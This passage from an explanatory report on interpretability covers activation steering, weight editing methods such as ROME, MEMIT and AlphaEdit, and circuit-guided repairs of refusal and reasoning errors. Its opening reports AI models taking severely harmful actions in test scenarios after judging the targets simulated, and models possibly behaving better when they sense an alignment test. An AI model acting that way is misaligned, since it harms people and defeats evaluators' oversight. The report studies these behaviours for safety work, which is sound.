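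Two kinds of awareness complicate these results, and they may work in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily, while one that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave better. Anthropic's own scenarios illustrate the first problem. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. (These rates aren't comparable with AISI's, because Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity, and its automated tester actively tried to provoke misbehaviour.)

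A low rate can also result from practical obstacles, which is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but it mainly cited such obstacles as its reasons for stopping, whereas newer Claude models mainly said that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 suggests one way to approach the disagreement. Researchers could suppress Mythos 5.1's representations of being tested and repeat AISI's scenarios. If the rate of attacks stayed low, that would strengthen the case that better training explains it. If the rate rose, they would still have to show that they had suppressed awareness of the test and not general caution.

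### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Progress towards complete explanations had been slow, and sparse autoencoders had disappointed the team on practical tasks where simpler methods did as well or better. They also worried that without a measurable task, researchers could produce attractive explanations and never learn that they were wrong. They now prefer to start with a safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. They cited the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful work that didn't need a full account of the model.

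Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction a year later, when Lindsey's December 2026 update emphasised root causes. One reason for the shift is that alignment training often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. AISI's results are consistent with this, since Mythos 5 gave acceptable answers to direct questions but still attacked when it resumed its task.

The summer's incidents mostly support this practical approach. Researchers learned more by editing transcripts than by reading activations. Editing was enough to show, without identifying a circuit, that Opus 4.7 responded to whether an action was allowed rather than whether the situation was real.

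Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that researchers have been finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that a real understanding of the mechanism lets developers fix the underlying problem instead of patching the cases they notice. Behavioural tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and Anthropic admits it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution. Its researchers still can't say whether Mythos 5 internally represented its targets as real while calling them simulated. Further reruns could show more precisely when the model attacks, but finding out how it represented its targets would take better tools for reading its activations.

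## How can activations and weights be edited?

Developers can act on a suspected cause by changing the model's activations each time it runs, or by editing its weights, a permanent change that applies wherever the model runs. When Anthropic suppressed test-related directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, it changed only the activations, so the model was the same afterwards.

### Adding, projecting and clamping

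Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, write the simplest form of steering as:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector (such as the trait vectors for refusal and sycophancy), and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering has no effect if $\alpha$ is too small and makes the text incoherent if it is too large.

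Projection removes whatever the activation already contains along a direction. If $v$ has length 1, the formula is:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 removes that part completely, a smaller value weakens it, and a value above 1 reverses it.

Clamping holds a sparse autoencoder feature at a chosen strength $c$. If the feature's current activation is $a_j$ and its direction is $d_j$, then:

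$$h' = h + (c - a_j)\,d_j$$

Setting $c$ to zero suppresses the feature, and setting it to a high value forces the feature on. Because the formula adds only the difference, it keeps the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the feature's activation equals the first coordinate. These are the results for an activation that contains the feature and one that doesn't:

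| Change | (3, 4) becomes | (0, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction with $\alpha = -3$ | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Project the direction out | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Clamp the feature to 5 | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |

Addition and projection have the same effect on the first activation. But addition also pushes the second, which needed no correction, to −3, a value the model might never produce by itself. Projection is therefore safer for suppressing something that is only sometimes present. Unlike addition and clamping, it can't introduce a behaviour that is absent. None of the three methods shows that the model normally uses the direction to produce the behaviour.

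### Steering only when a detector fires

A refusal vector that is always on makes a model refuse harmless requests too. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a small Qwen model with such a vector wouldn't name two countries that use the euro. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), adds the vector only if the activation resembles a second vector $c$, which represents a type of prompt:

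$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$. If $c$ is (1, 0) and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.5, an activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 and triggers steering, while (1, 4) has a similarity of 0.24 and doesn't. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to the projection. Once the condition is met, the software steers every later token of the reply.

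To build a detector for harmful requests, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless one. They then searched automatically for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. An operator can combine several detectors, for example to make the model refuse prompts about adult content or social stereotypes.

*C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared the two kinds of steering on prompts about crime. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused 42.2% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones. Steering every prompt raised these rates to 84.6% and 25%, while CAST raised them to 81.8% and only 1.8%.

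The detector was less reliable in other models. In Llama 3.2 3B, CAST raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 25.4% to 41.2%, while constant steering raised it to 75.2%, so the detector probably missed many harmful prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, CAST and constant steering gave identical results, and both refused 48.6% of harmless prompts, so the detector was apparently triggered by every prompt. Kasliwal and colleagues chose the settings for these methods by rule of thumb, and better tuning might have avoided some of the failures.

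In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) decide separately for each token of the reply whether to edit the activation. They first learn 800 recurring activation patterns and count how often each appears in harmful replies. While the model writes, the software matches each activation to the nearest pattern. If that pattern is more common than average in harmful replies, it rotates the activation towards a nearby benign pattern without changing its length.

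They tested Qwen3-8B on prompts that had originally led to harmful replies, and on others that had led to safe ones:

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Refusals on the safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.3% | 24.8% |
| Constant refusal steering | 0% | 96.5% |
| CAST | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| TRACE | 30.6% | 25.4% |

Across three models and two datasets, TRACE never changed the refusal rate on safe prompts by much more than one percentage point. It also stopped more attacks than CAST in four of the six comparisons. However, in three of the six, the text produced at the chosen strength failed one of four quality checks.

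### What runtime changes need at deployment

All of these methods need access to the model's activations, which users don't get through a company's ordinary interface. The operator has to add a hook, a piece of code that intercepts the activations at the right layer, and keep it working when the serving software changes.

| Change | What the operator stores | Work at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | A vector and a strength | Add the vector |
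| Projection | A direction | Measure the activation along it, then subtract |
| Clamping | The feature's encoder weights and direction | Compute the feature's activation, then add the difference |
| Conditional steering | A detector as well as the steering vector | Check the condition until it is met, then steer |

Kasliwal and colleagues object that editing activations adds overhead to every reply. The extra arithmetic is tiny compared with running the model, so the added complexity is probably the greater burden.

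Some of these changes can be made permanent. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to adding a constant bias to the layer's output. Projecting a direction (a unit vector $v$) out of a block's output is equivalent to replacing the block's last matrix $W$ with $(I - vv^\top)W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Conditional steering and clamping depend on the current activation in ways that a fixed change to one matrix can't reproduce.

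### An MLP block as a store of key–value pairs

Most research on permanent edits has been about facts. After causal tracing had pointed to the middle MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues tested the result by trying to rewrite facts there. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP block as a memory. The neuron activations that enter the matrix form a key $k$, and the output $y = Wk$ is the value that the memory returns. (These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention heads.)

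Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. The method has three steps:

1. **Choose the key.** Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token. This gives $k_*$.
2. **Choose the value.** Use gradient descent to find an output $y_*$ that makes "Paris" probable when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as the same sort of thing.
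3. **Change the matrix** so that $k_*$ produces $y_*$.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

Let $\Delta$ be the change to the matrix $W$, and let $r = y_* - Wk_*$ be the correction needed in its output for the chosen key $k_*$. The edit must satisfy $\Delta k_* = r$. Many choices of $\Delta$ satisfy this, and ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys.

If those keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, the total squared disturbance is $\|\Delta K\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top)$, where $C = KK^\top$ is the covariance of the keys, apart from a scaling factor and without subtracting their mean. The keys from training aren't available, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

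To minimise the disturbance subject to the constraint, we introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top) - \Lambda^\top(\Delta k_* - r)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Substituting this into the constraint gives $\Lambda = r / (k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*)$, and therefore:

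$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every column of $\Delta$ is a multiple of $r$, so $\Delta$ has rank one. Meng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that $W$ was already the best least-squares fit to the pairs it stored.

On a question-answering test with GPT-2 XL, single edits of this kind produced the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

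### Where collateral change comes from

The edit also affects any other key $k$, which receives a share of the correction:

$$\Delta k = s(k)\,r, \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix. If the edited key is (1, 0), an input with key (0.6, 0.8) then receives 0.6 of the correction. If $W$ is also the identity matrix and the correction is (0, 2), the edit changes the output for (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 2), as intended. But it also changes the output for (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 2.0), adding 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the second component.

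The covariance reduces this damage if the affected keys are common. Suppose the model's keys are ten times as concentrated along (0.6, 0.8) as at right angles to it, measured by their squared size:

| Input key | Share if $C$ is the identity | Share if keys near (0.6, 0.8) are common |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.64 |

The common key is now almost unaffected, but (0, 1), which the simpler edit left unchanged, receives −0.64 times the correction. The total disturbance is smaller because the edit has shifted the damage to inputs that are rarer in the sample. If the sample contains few examples of an important kind of input, the formula gives little weight to disturbing it.

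Other sentences about the same subject are harder to protect from the edit. The key is computed at the last token of "Space Needle" and doesn't depend on the tokens that follow, so "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key and both receive the full correction. Whether the model still names the right architect depends on the choice of $y_*$, and changing $C$ cannot help.

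### Spreading thousands of edits with MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. If $K_1$ contains the new keys as columns and $R$ the correction for each, the update for one layer is:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the covariance of the old keys, multiplied by a factor that sets their importance. This formula balances errors on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones, so it no longer forces each new key to produce exactly the new value. With one new key at (1, 0) and $C_0$ equal to the identity, the edited key receives only half of the correction, and the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 0.3 of it.

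MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. The method first finds what the residual stream should contain after the last of these layers. The first layer then supplies a sixth of the required change, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the activations after changing each layer, because each change alters the input to later layers.

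After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model produced the intended answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model produced the intended answer only 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

### AlphaEdit and its protected keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent disturbance altogether instead of minimising it. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and build a projection matrix $P$ such that $PK_0 = 0$. Replacing the edit $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$ then leaves the output for every protected key unchanged:

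$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

If (0.6, 0.8) is the only protected key in our example, the edit can use only the part of an input at right angles to it, along (0.8, −0.6). The edited key (1, 0) still receives the full correction, if we ignore a small regularisation term, and the protected key receives none. But (0, 1) now receives −0.75 times the correction. AlphaEdit behaves like ROME with an infinite weight on the protected keys, so it shifts even more of the damage to unprotected ones. If we also protect (0, 1), no direction is left, so the edit becomes impossible.

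Real models come close to this last situation. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the sampled keys typically extend in every direction, so no nonzero edit leaves them all unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore treat directions in which the keys are very weak (eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$ below 0.01) as if they were empty, which means each edit slightly disturbs the protected facts. Liu and colleagues found that, across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the total disturbance from AlphaEdit was often greater than that from methods without the projection, such as MEMIT.

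The protection also assumes that the sample represents everything worth preserving, a limitation that *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) also notes. In Fang and colleagues' own test, 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 lowered the score for leaving related facts alone from 89.5% to 67.9%, which was still better than MEMIT's 51.6%. AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME.

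### How these methods fare in recent tests

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits. But at 5,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only about 49% of cases in all four models they tested, no better than chance. GPT-J's score was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the probabilities looked right, although a fault in the published code may be partly responsible.

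The method also worked poorly on Gemma 2 2B, where the new answer won in only 45% of cases. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step after each MLP block in Gemma 2, which rescales the correction before it reaches the residual stream. Results on Phi-3 were also near chance, but they had been near chance before editing, so the test itself may have been flawed.

Liu and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of edits for which the new answer was the model's most probable one. They made the edits one at a time, and gave every method in this table a term that protects earlier edits:

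| Method | Llama 3 8B: 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | GPT-J: 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's projection but adds back a penalty for disturbing the protected keys. It also recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits to cover the facts it has already changed.

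*ALOE* (2026) reports much earlier failures. ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their effect on two Llama models within 1,301 edits. The difference may come from whether earlier edits are protected. Without that protection, BetaEdit's own score on Llama 3 fell from 95.6% to zero at 2,000 edits.

These scores may also overstate how well the methods work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) edits models to correct their wrong answers, then retests them with a standard question-answering evaluation. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this work shows that edits can succeed less often when people ask natural questions and the model answers freely. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that weight edits consistently damaged general abilities, and that simply retrieving the new information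 when the model needs it worked better in every condition they tested.

An investigator repairing one anomaly may need only a few edits, so a collapse after 5,000 edits matters less to them than to someone updating thousands of facts. A greater difficulty is that ROME and its successors need a subject whose last token supplies a distinctive key, and a habit such as answering in Russian has no such subject. Liu and colleagues instead anchored edits to the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". On Llama 3, only 54.7% of the edits worked after 300 edits, and none worked after 2,000.

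### HeadEdit, a change at the output matrix

*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent method, designed for editing behaviours instead of facts. It is based on the observation that a model's final activation $h$ can contain the information needed for the right behaviour even when the model behaves wrongly. *HeadEdit* therefore leaves the layers unchanged and corrects the step where the output matrix $W_U$ turns $h$ into logits.

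They collect pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts and subtract the model's final-layer activations for the good reply from those for the bad one. After subtracting the average difference, they use singular value decomposition to find up to eight directions along which the differences vary most. With these directions as the columns of $V$, the change in the logits is:

$$\Delta z = -\alpha\,(W_U V)(V^\top h)$$

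This is the projection formula with several directions. The correction varies with the prompt because $V^\top h$ does, and it affects the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't require a list of words to suppress, such as "sorry". It is equivalent to a low-rank edit of $W_U$, but He and colleagues apply it at runtime and leave the stored matrix unchanged. Editing only the first position of the reply was enough to improve behaviour.

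They tested three small models on deciding when to use a tool, answering harmless requests while refusing unsafe ones, and sticking to correct facts when a user disagrees. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations:

| Model | Tool decisions | Refusal decisions | Facts under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% → 66.1% | 60.6% → 71.6% | 37.8% → 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% → 54.9% | 65.7% → 70.3% | 25.3% → 30.9% |
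| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2% → 67.0% | 85.1% → 86.9% | 42.7% → 49.4% |

HeadEdit was more accurate than any of four steering methods in seven of the nine cases. Some gains were small, though, and Gemma still got most of the facts wrong. Random directions had almost no effect, even when He and colleagues scaled them to change the logits by the same amount.

They also tested their premise on Qwen's tool decisions. A simple classifier using the final activation before the reply began predicted whether a tool was needed with a score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance. HeadEdit corrected 56.8% of the model's mistakes when this classifier and another that used only the eight directions were both right, but only 16.0% when both were wrong. This supports the idea that the method mainly helps when the model has the relevant information but fails to act on it.

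Preference training with DPO on the same pairs did better on some tasks. For example, it raised Llama's accuracy on facts under pressure to 61.0%, but it lowered accuracy on tool decisions to 61.6%. Adding HeadEdit to the DPO-trained models, with the directions and settings from the original models, improved six of the nine results and worsened three.

On general tests of mathematics and science with Qwen3-4B, four of six scores stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the original. The correction for facts under pressure caused the largest changes, lowering the mathematics score by 5.2 points and raising the science score by 3.8.

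## Does knowing the circuit lead to a better repair?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers where a model recalls facts, then edited facts in those layers. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found the right layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by making the same edits in other layers too.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, causal tracing gave every layer a score, based on how far restoring the MLP outputs around that layer brought back the right answer. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine different layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

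$$\text{edit score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93 / 0.98 = 0.95.

Edits did not work best in the layers where the fact being edited had a high tracing score, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing score and edit score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8%.

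ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

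Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. For illustration, suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 6 to the logit of "Seattle" relative to "Paris". If an edit to layer 6 adds 10 to "Paris", then "Paris" wins by 4, even though layers 16 to 20 contribute the same as before. Hase and colleagues offer this kind of overriding as a hypothesis, but they would find it surprising if true, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones.

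On this view, tracing shows where a model carries a fact, which may not be the best place to change it. Tracing still helped ROME by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens.

An edit that only overrides a fact leaves the original in the weights, where it may resurface. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish the components that look up a fact from the later ones that turn it into an answer. For example, an early MLP block might add "basketball" to the residual stream at an athlete's name, and later components would read it from there. They argue that causal tracing tends to select the later components because it ranks components by their effect on the output.

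To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, then chose the MLP blocks where accuracy rose sharply. This method differs from tracing in that it identifies a particular step of the computation, but it is no more fine-grained, because it selects whole blocks.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, updating only the selected components. They gave the lookup, tracing and random selections the same number of trainable parameters, and also trained the whole model for comparison. They trained every version on the new answers, correct facts about other athletes and ordinary text.

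The differences appeared when the researchers used multiple-choice questions instead. Models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes whose sports had been changed, then tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after tracing-guided edits, but only about 20% after lookup-stage edits. After the tracing-guided edits, classifiers could still identify the original sport from early layers almost perfectly.

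The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the new answer appears, while Guo and colleagues mainly measured whether the old one stays gone. Guo and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result that edits guided by tracing often do no better than training the whole model. The advantage they found for their own method has limits. When the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, most choices of which parts of the model to edit performed about equally. They also relied on earlier work that had mapped how models recall facts, which an investigator facing an unfamiliar fault would not have.

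### SHIFT, where a person reads the circuit

Knowing the circuit should help most when the fault can't be detected from the training data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds such a case from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The researchers trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using a training set in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier that had learned gender instead of profession would make no mistakes on this data, so more training on it wouldn't help.

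Their method, SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming), first finds the circuit of sparse autoencoder features behind the classifier's answers. A person then inspects the features and sets to zero any that seem irrelevant to the task. For example, they would remove a feature for female pronouns but keep one for hospital work. The researchers can also retrain the classifier on the features that remain.

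Marks and colleagues tested the result on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. SHIFT removed almost all of the classifier's dependence on gender, and most of the improvement came from zeroing the features rather than from retraining. For comparison, they used the balanced set to find the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender, and removed those instead. Removing the features the person had chosen without the balanced set worked just as well.

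Ordinary training is enough when balanced data is available, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier trained on the balanced set as the upper bound for this task. SHIFT is therefore most useful when nobody has examples that separate the right rule from the wrong one. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the reading step in SHIFT, using either a language model as judge or a probe that detects gender. The probe needs gender labels, so using it loses part of SHIFT's advantage.

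SHIFT depends on someone recognising the unwanted signal, and removing a feature can also damage the intended signal. A classifier that chooses between two professions is far simpler than a model that writes replies. Still, this is the clearest case in which reading a circuit supplied information that the training data lacked.

### RESCUE, from wrong answers to selected weights

Most mistakes have no obvious feature for a person to remove. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) search automatically for the weights involved, then use circuit-restricted tuning, which is further training that can change only the parameters of an identified circuit. They studied mistakes that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct make in mathematics and medicine.

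The MLP blocks in these models each have three weight matrices, and the method can switch off any row of any of them. It leaves the attention heads alone. A circuit is normally the set of parts that reproduces a behaviour, but here it is the set of rows whose removal turns wrong answers into right ones. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on practice questions. Keep its correct answers as a "clean" set, and have another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
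2. Freeze the weights and learn a mask that switches off some of the rows, so that the corrected answers become more probable and the clean answers stay probable.
3. Refine the mask by reinforcement learning on answers that the masked model writes itself.
4. Switch rows back on in small groups, starting with the least important, as long as accuracy holds up.
5. Remove the mask and train only the rows that were still switched off, using the corrected answers.

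In the second step, each row has a mask value $m$ between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and the method minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} + \lambda_{\text{clean}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_{\text{keep}}\,\bar{m} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sens}}$$

The first two terms are the losses on the corrected and clean answers. The third is the average mask value, which weakly pushes rows towards being off, and the fourth protects rows that the clean answers depend on. The model always runs with the mask values rounded to 0 or 1, while the gradients adjust the unrounded values. A cap limits how many rows of each matrix can be off.

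The third step is needed because a corrected answer is a fixed text. When the model writes its own answer, an early slip can lead it somewhere the corrected text never goes. The masked model therefore writes four answers to each question, and each gets a reward $r$ for its final answer and its reasoning. The method compares each reward with the average for that question:

$$A = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{s}$$

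Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the four rewards. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the mask changes to make the first two answers more likely.

### How well RESCUE works

The main experiment used the repair set, a mixed set of questions that the models had mostly got wrong. GSM8K is a public benchmark of school mathematics problems. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weight matrices.

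| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of MLP rows in the circuit | 1.40% | 1.49% |
| Repair set, original model | 6.0% | 0% |
| Repair set, circuit switched off | 69.0% | 50.5% |
| Repair set, circuit tuned | 75.5% | 53.5% |
| GSM8K, original model | 73% | 80% |
| GSM8K, circuit tuned | 77% | 91% |
| GSM8K, LoRA | 50% | 88% |
| Eight other tests, original model | 62.38% | 66.63% |
| Eight other tests, circuit tuned | 61.25% | 66.63% |
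| Eight other tests, LoRA | 56.63% | 66.75% |

The most impressive results come from different models. Llama rose from 6.0% to 75.5% on the repair set but gained only 4 points on GSM8K. Qwen gained 11 points on GSM8K, finishing 3 points ahead of LoRA, but still failed nearly half of its repair set. Liu and colleagues also report that the models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on the eight other tests across 20 separate repairs.

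The repair-set scores include the training questions, which made up three quarters of the set, so a model that had only memorised those answers could score 75%. GSM8K is a better test because its test questions were not used in the repair, but a 3-point lead from a single random seed could be chance. LoRA's drop on Llama, from 73% to 50%, suggests that its settings were poor, which would make it a weak baseline.

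The medical results give more reason for doubt, because tuning the circuit corrected most answers to the questions chosen for repair but hardly improved medical answers in general. On the repair set from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, tuning the circuit raised accuracy from 3.0% to 78.5% in Qwen and from 0% to 81.0% in Llama, while LoRA reached about 65% in both. On the public version of the test, Qwen rose only from 59% to 60%, the same as with LoRA, and Llama stayed at 59%.

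Liu and colleagues included a random-circuit control. For two kinds of mathematical mistake in each model, they took ten random masks with the same number of rows and applied the same mask learning and reinforcement learning. Switching off the resulting rows gave an average accuracy between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the circuits RESCUE found. So it clearly matters which rows are switched off. But the researchers never tuned the random circuits, and tuning produces the final repair. Training a random 1.4% of the rows on the corrected answers might have worked nearly as well.

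The circuits also depended partly on how the questions were worded. In Qwen, switching off the circuit for one kind of mistake raised accuracy from 1% to 91% on the original questions, but only from 17% to 25% when Gemini had rephrased them. Across five kinds of mistake, the average gain on rephrased questions was 15 percentage points in Qwen and 46 in Llama.

### Writing a refusal circuit into the weights

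Kasliwal and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison with C-ΔΘ, the method from their paper on selective refusal. It uses EAP-IG to rank parts of the last matrix in each MLP block by their effect on refusing a type of harmful request, and selects the highest-ranked parts in every layer. It then trains two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and the other to comply, and allows only the selected parameters to change. The difference between the copies gives the edit:

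$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta^+$ the refusing copy, $\theta^-$ the complying copy and $\alpha$ the strength. Fewer than 5% of the parameters typically change. Taking the difference between the two copies should cancel whatever both learned simply from training on these prompts.

Weight steering does the same subtraction as C-ΔΘ without restricting it to a circuit, so comparing the two shows what the restriction adds. On prompts about crime, Llama 3.2 3B refused 80.8% of harmful requests and 37.4% of harmless ones after weight steering, compared with 80.4% and 1.8% after C-ΔΘ. Across 30 combinations of six models and five types of harm, the models refused more than 10% of harmless requests in about half the combinations after weight steering, but in only one after C-ΔΘ.

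This might be because the method found the right parameters, or just because it changed fewer of them. To find out, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the whole procedure in two models with the lowest-ranked parts. The table gives the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, in that order:

| Type of harm | Gemma 3 4B, circuit | Gemma 3 4B, lowest-ranked | Llama 3.2 3B, circuit | Llama 3.2 3B, lowest-ranked |
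|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2% / 1.2% | 91.0% / 12.8% | 80.4% / 1.8% | 91.2% / 23.8% |
| Hate | 86.4% / 1.0% | 89.2% / 1.6% | 79.2% / 1.0% | 59.0% / 1.2% |
| Health | 47.2% / 1.0% | 82.8% / 36.4% | 34.4% / 3.4% | 21.0% / 1.3% |
| Legal | 24.4% / 2.8% | 82.0% / 37.6% | 27.8% / 4.8% | 7.6% / 0.2% |
| Sexual | 93.8% / 4.6% | 84.6% / 15.4% | 52.0% / 6.2% | 12.8% / 1.0% |

Editing the circuit usually gave a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In Llama, editing the lowest-ranked parts instead mostly produced fewer refusals of harmful requests. In Gemma, it produced plenty of refusals but was much less selective, except on hate, where there was almost no difference. So parts that attribution ranks as unimportant can still control refusal once they are trained, much as ROME could insert facts in almost any layer. A smaller $\alpha$ would probably have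 lowered Gemma's refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests, so a fairer test would compare the two edits at the same rate of refusals on harmless requests.

C-ΔΘ somewhat reduces general ability. The edit for crime lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 61.7% to 55.7%, although the other edits in these two models lowered scores by 2.2 points or less. All the results come from a single random seed.

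### Steer2Edit and its component scores

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a steering vector instead of a circuit. For each attention head and MLP neuron, they measure the cosine similarity $g$ between the component's average output and the vector. The strength of the edit to that component is:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\beta,\ 0)}{\rho(1 - \beta)}$$

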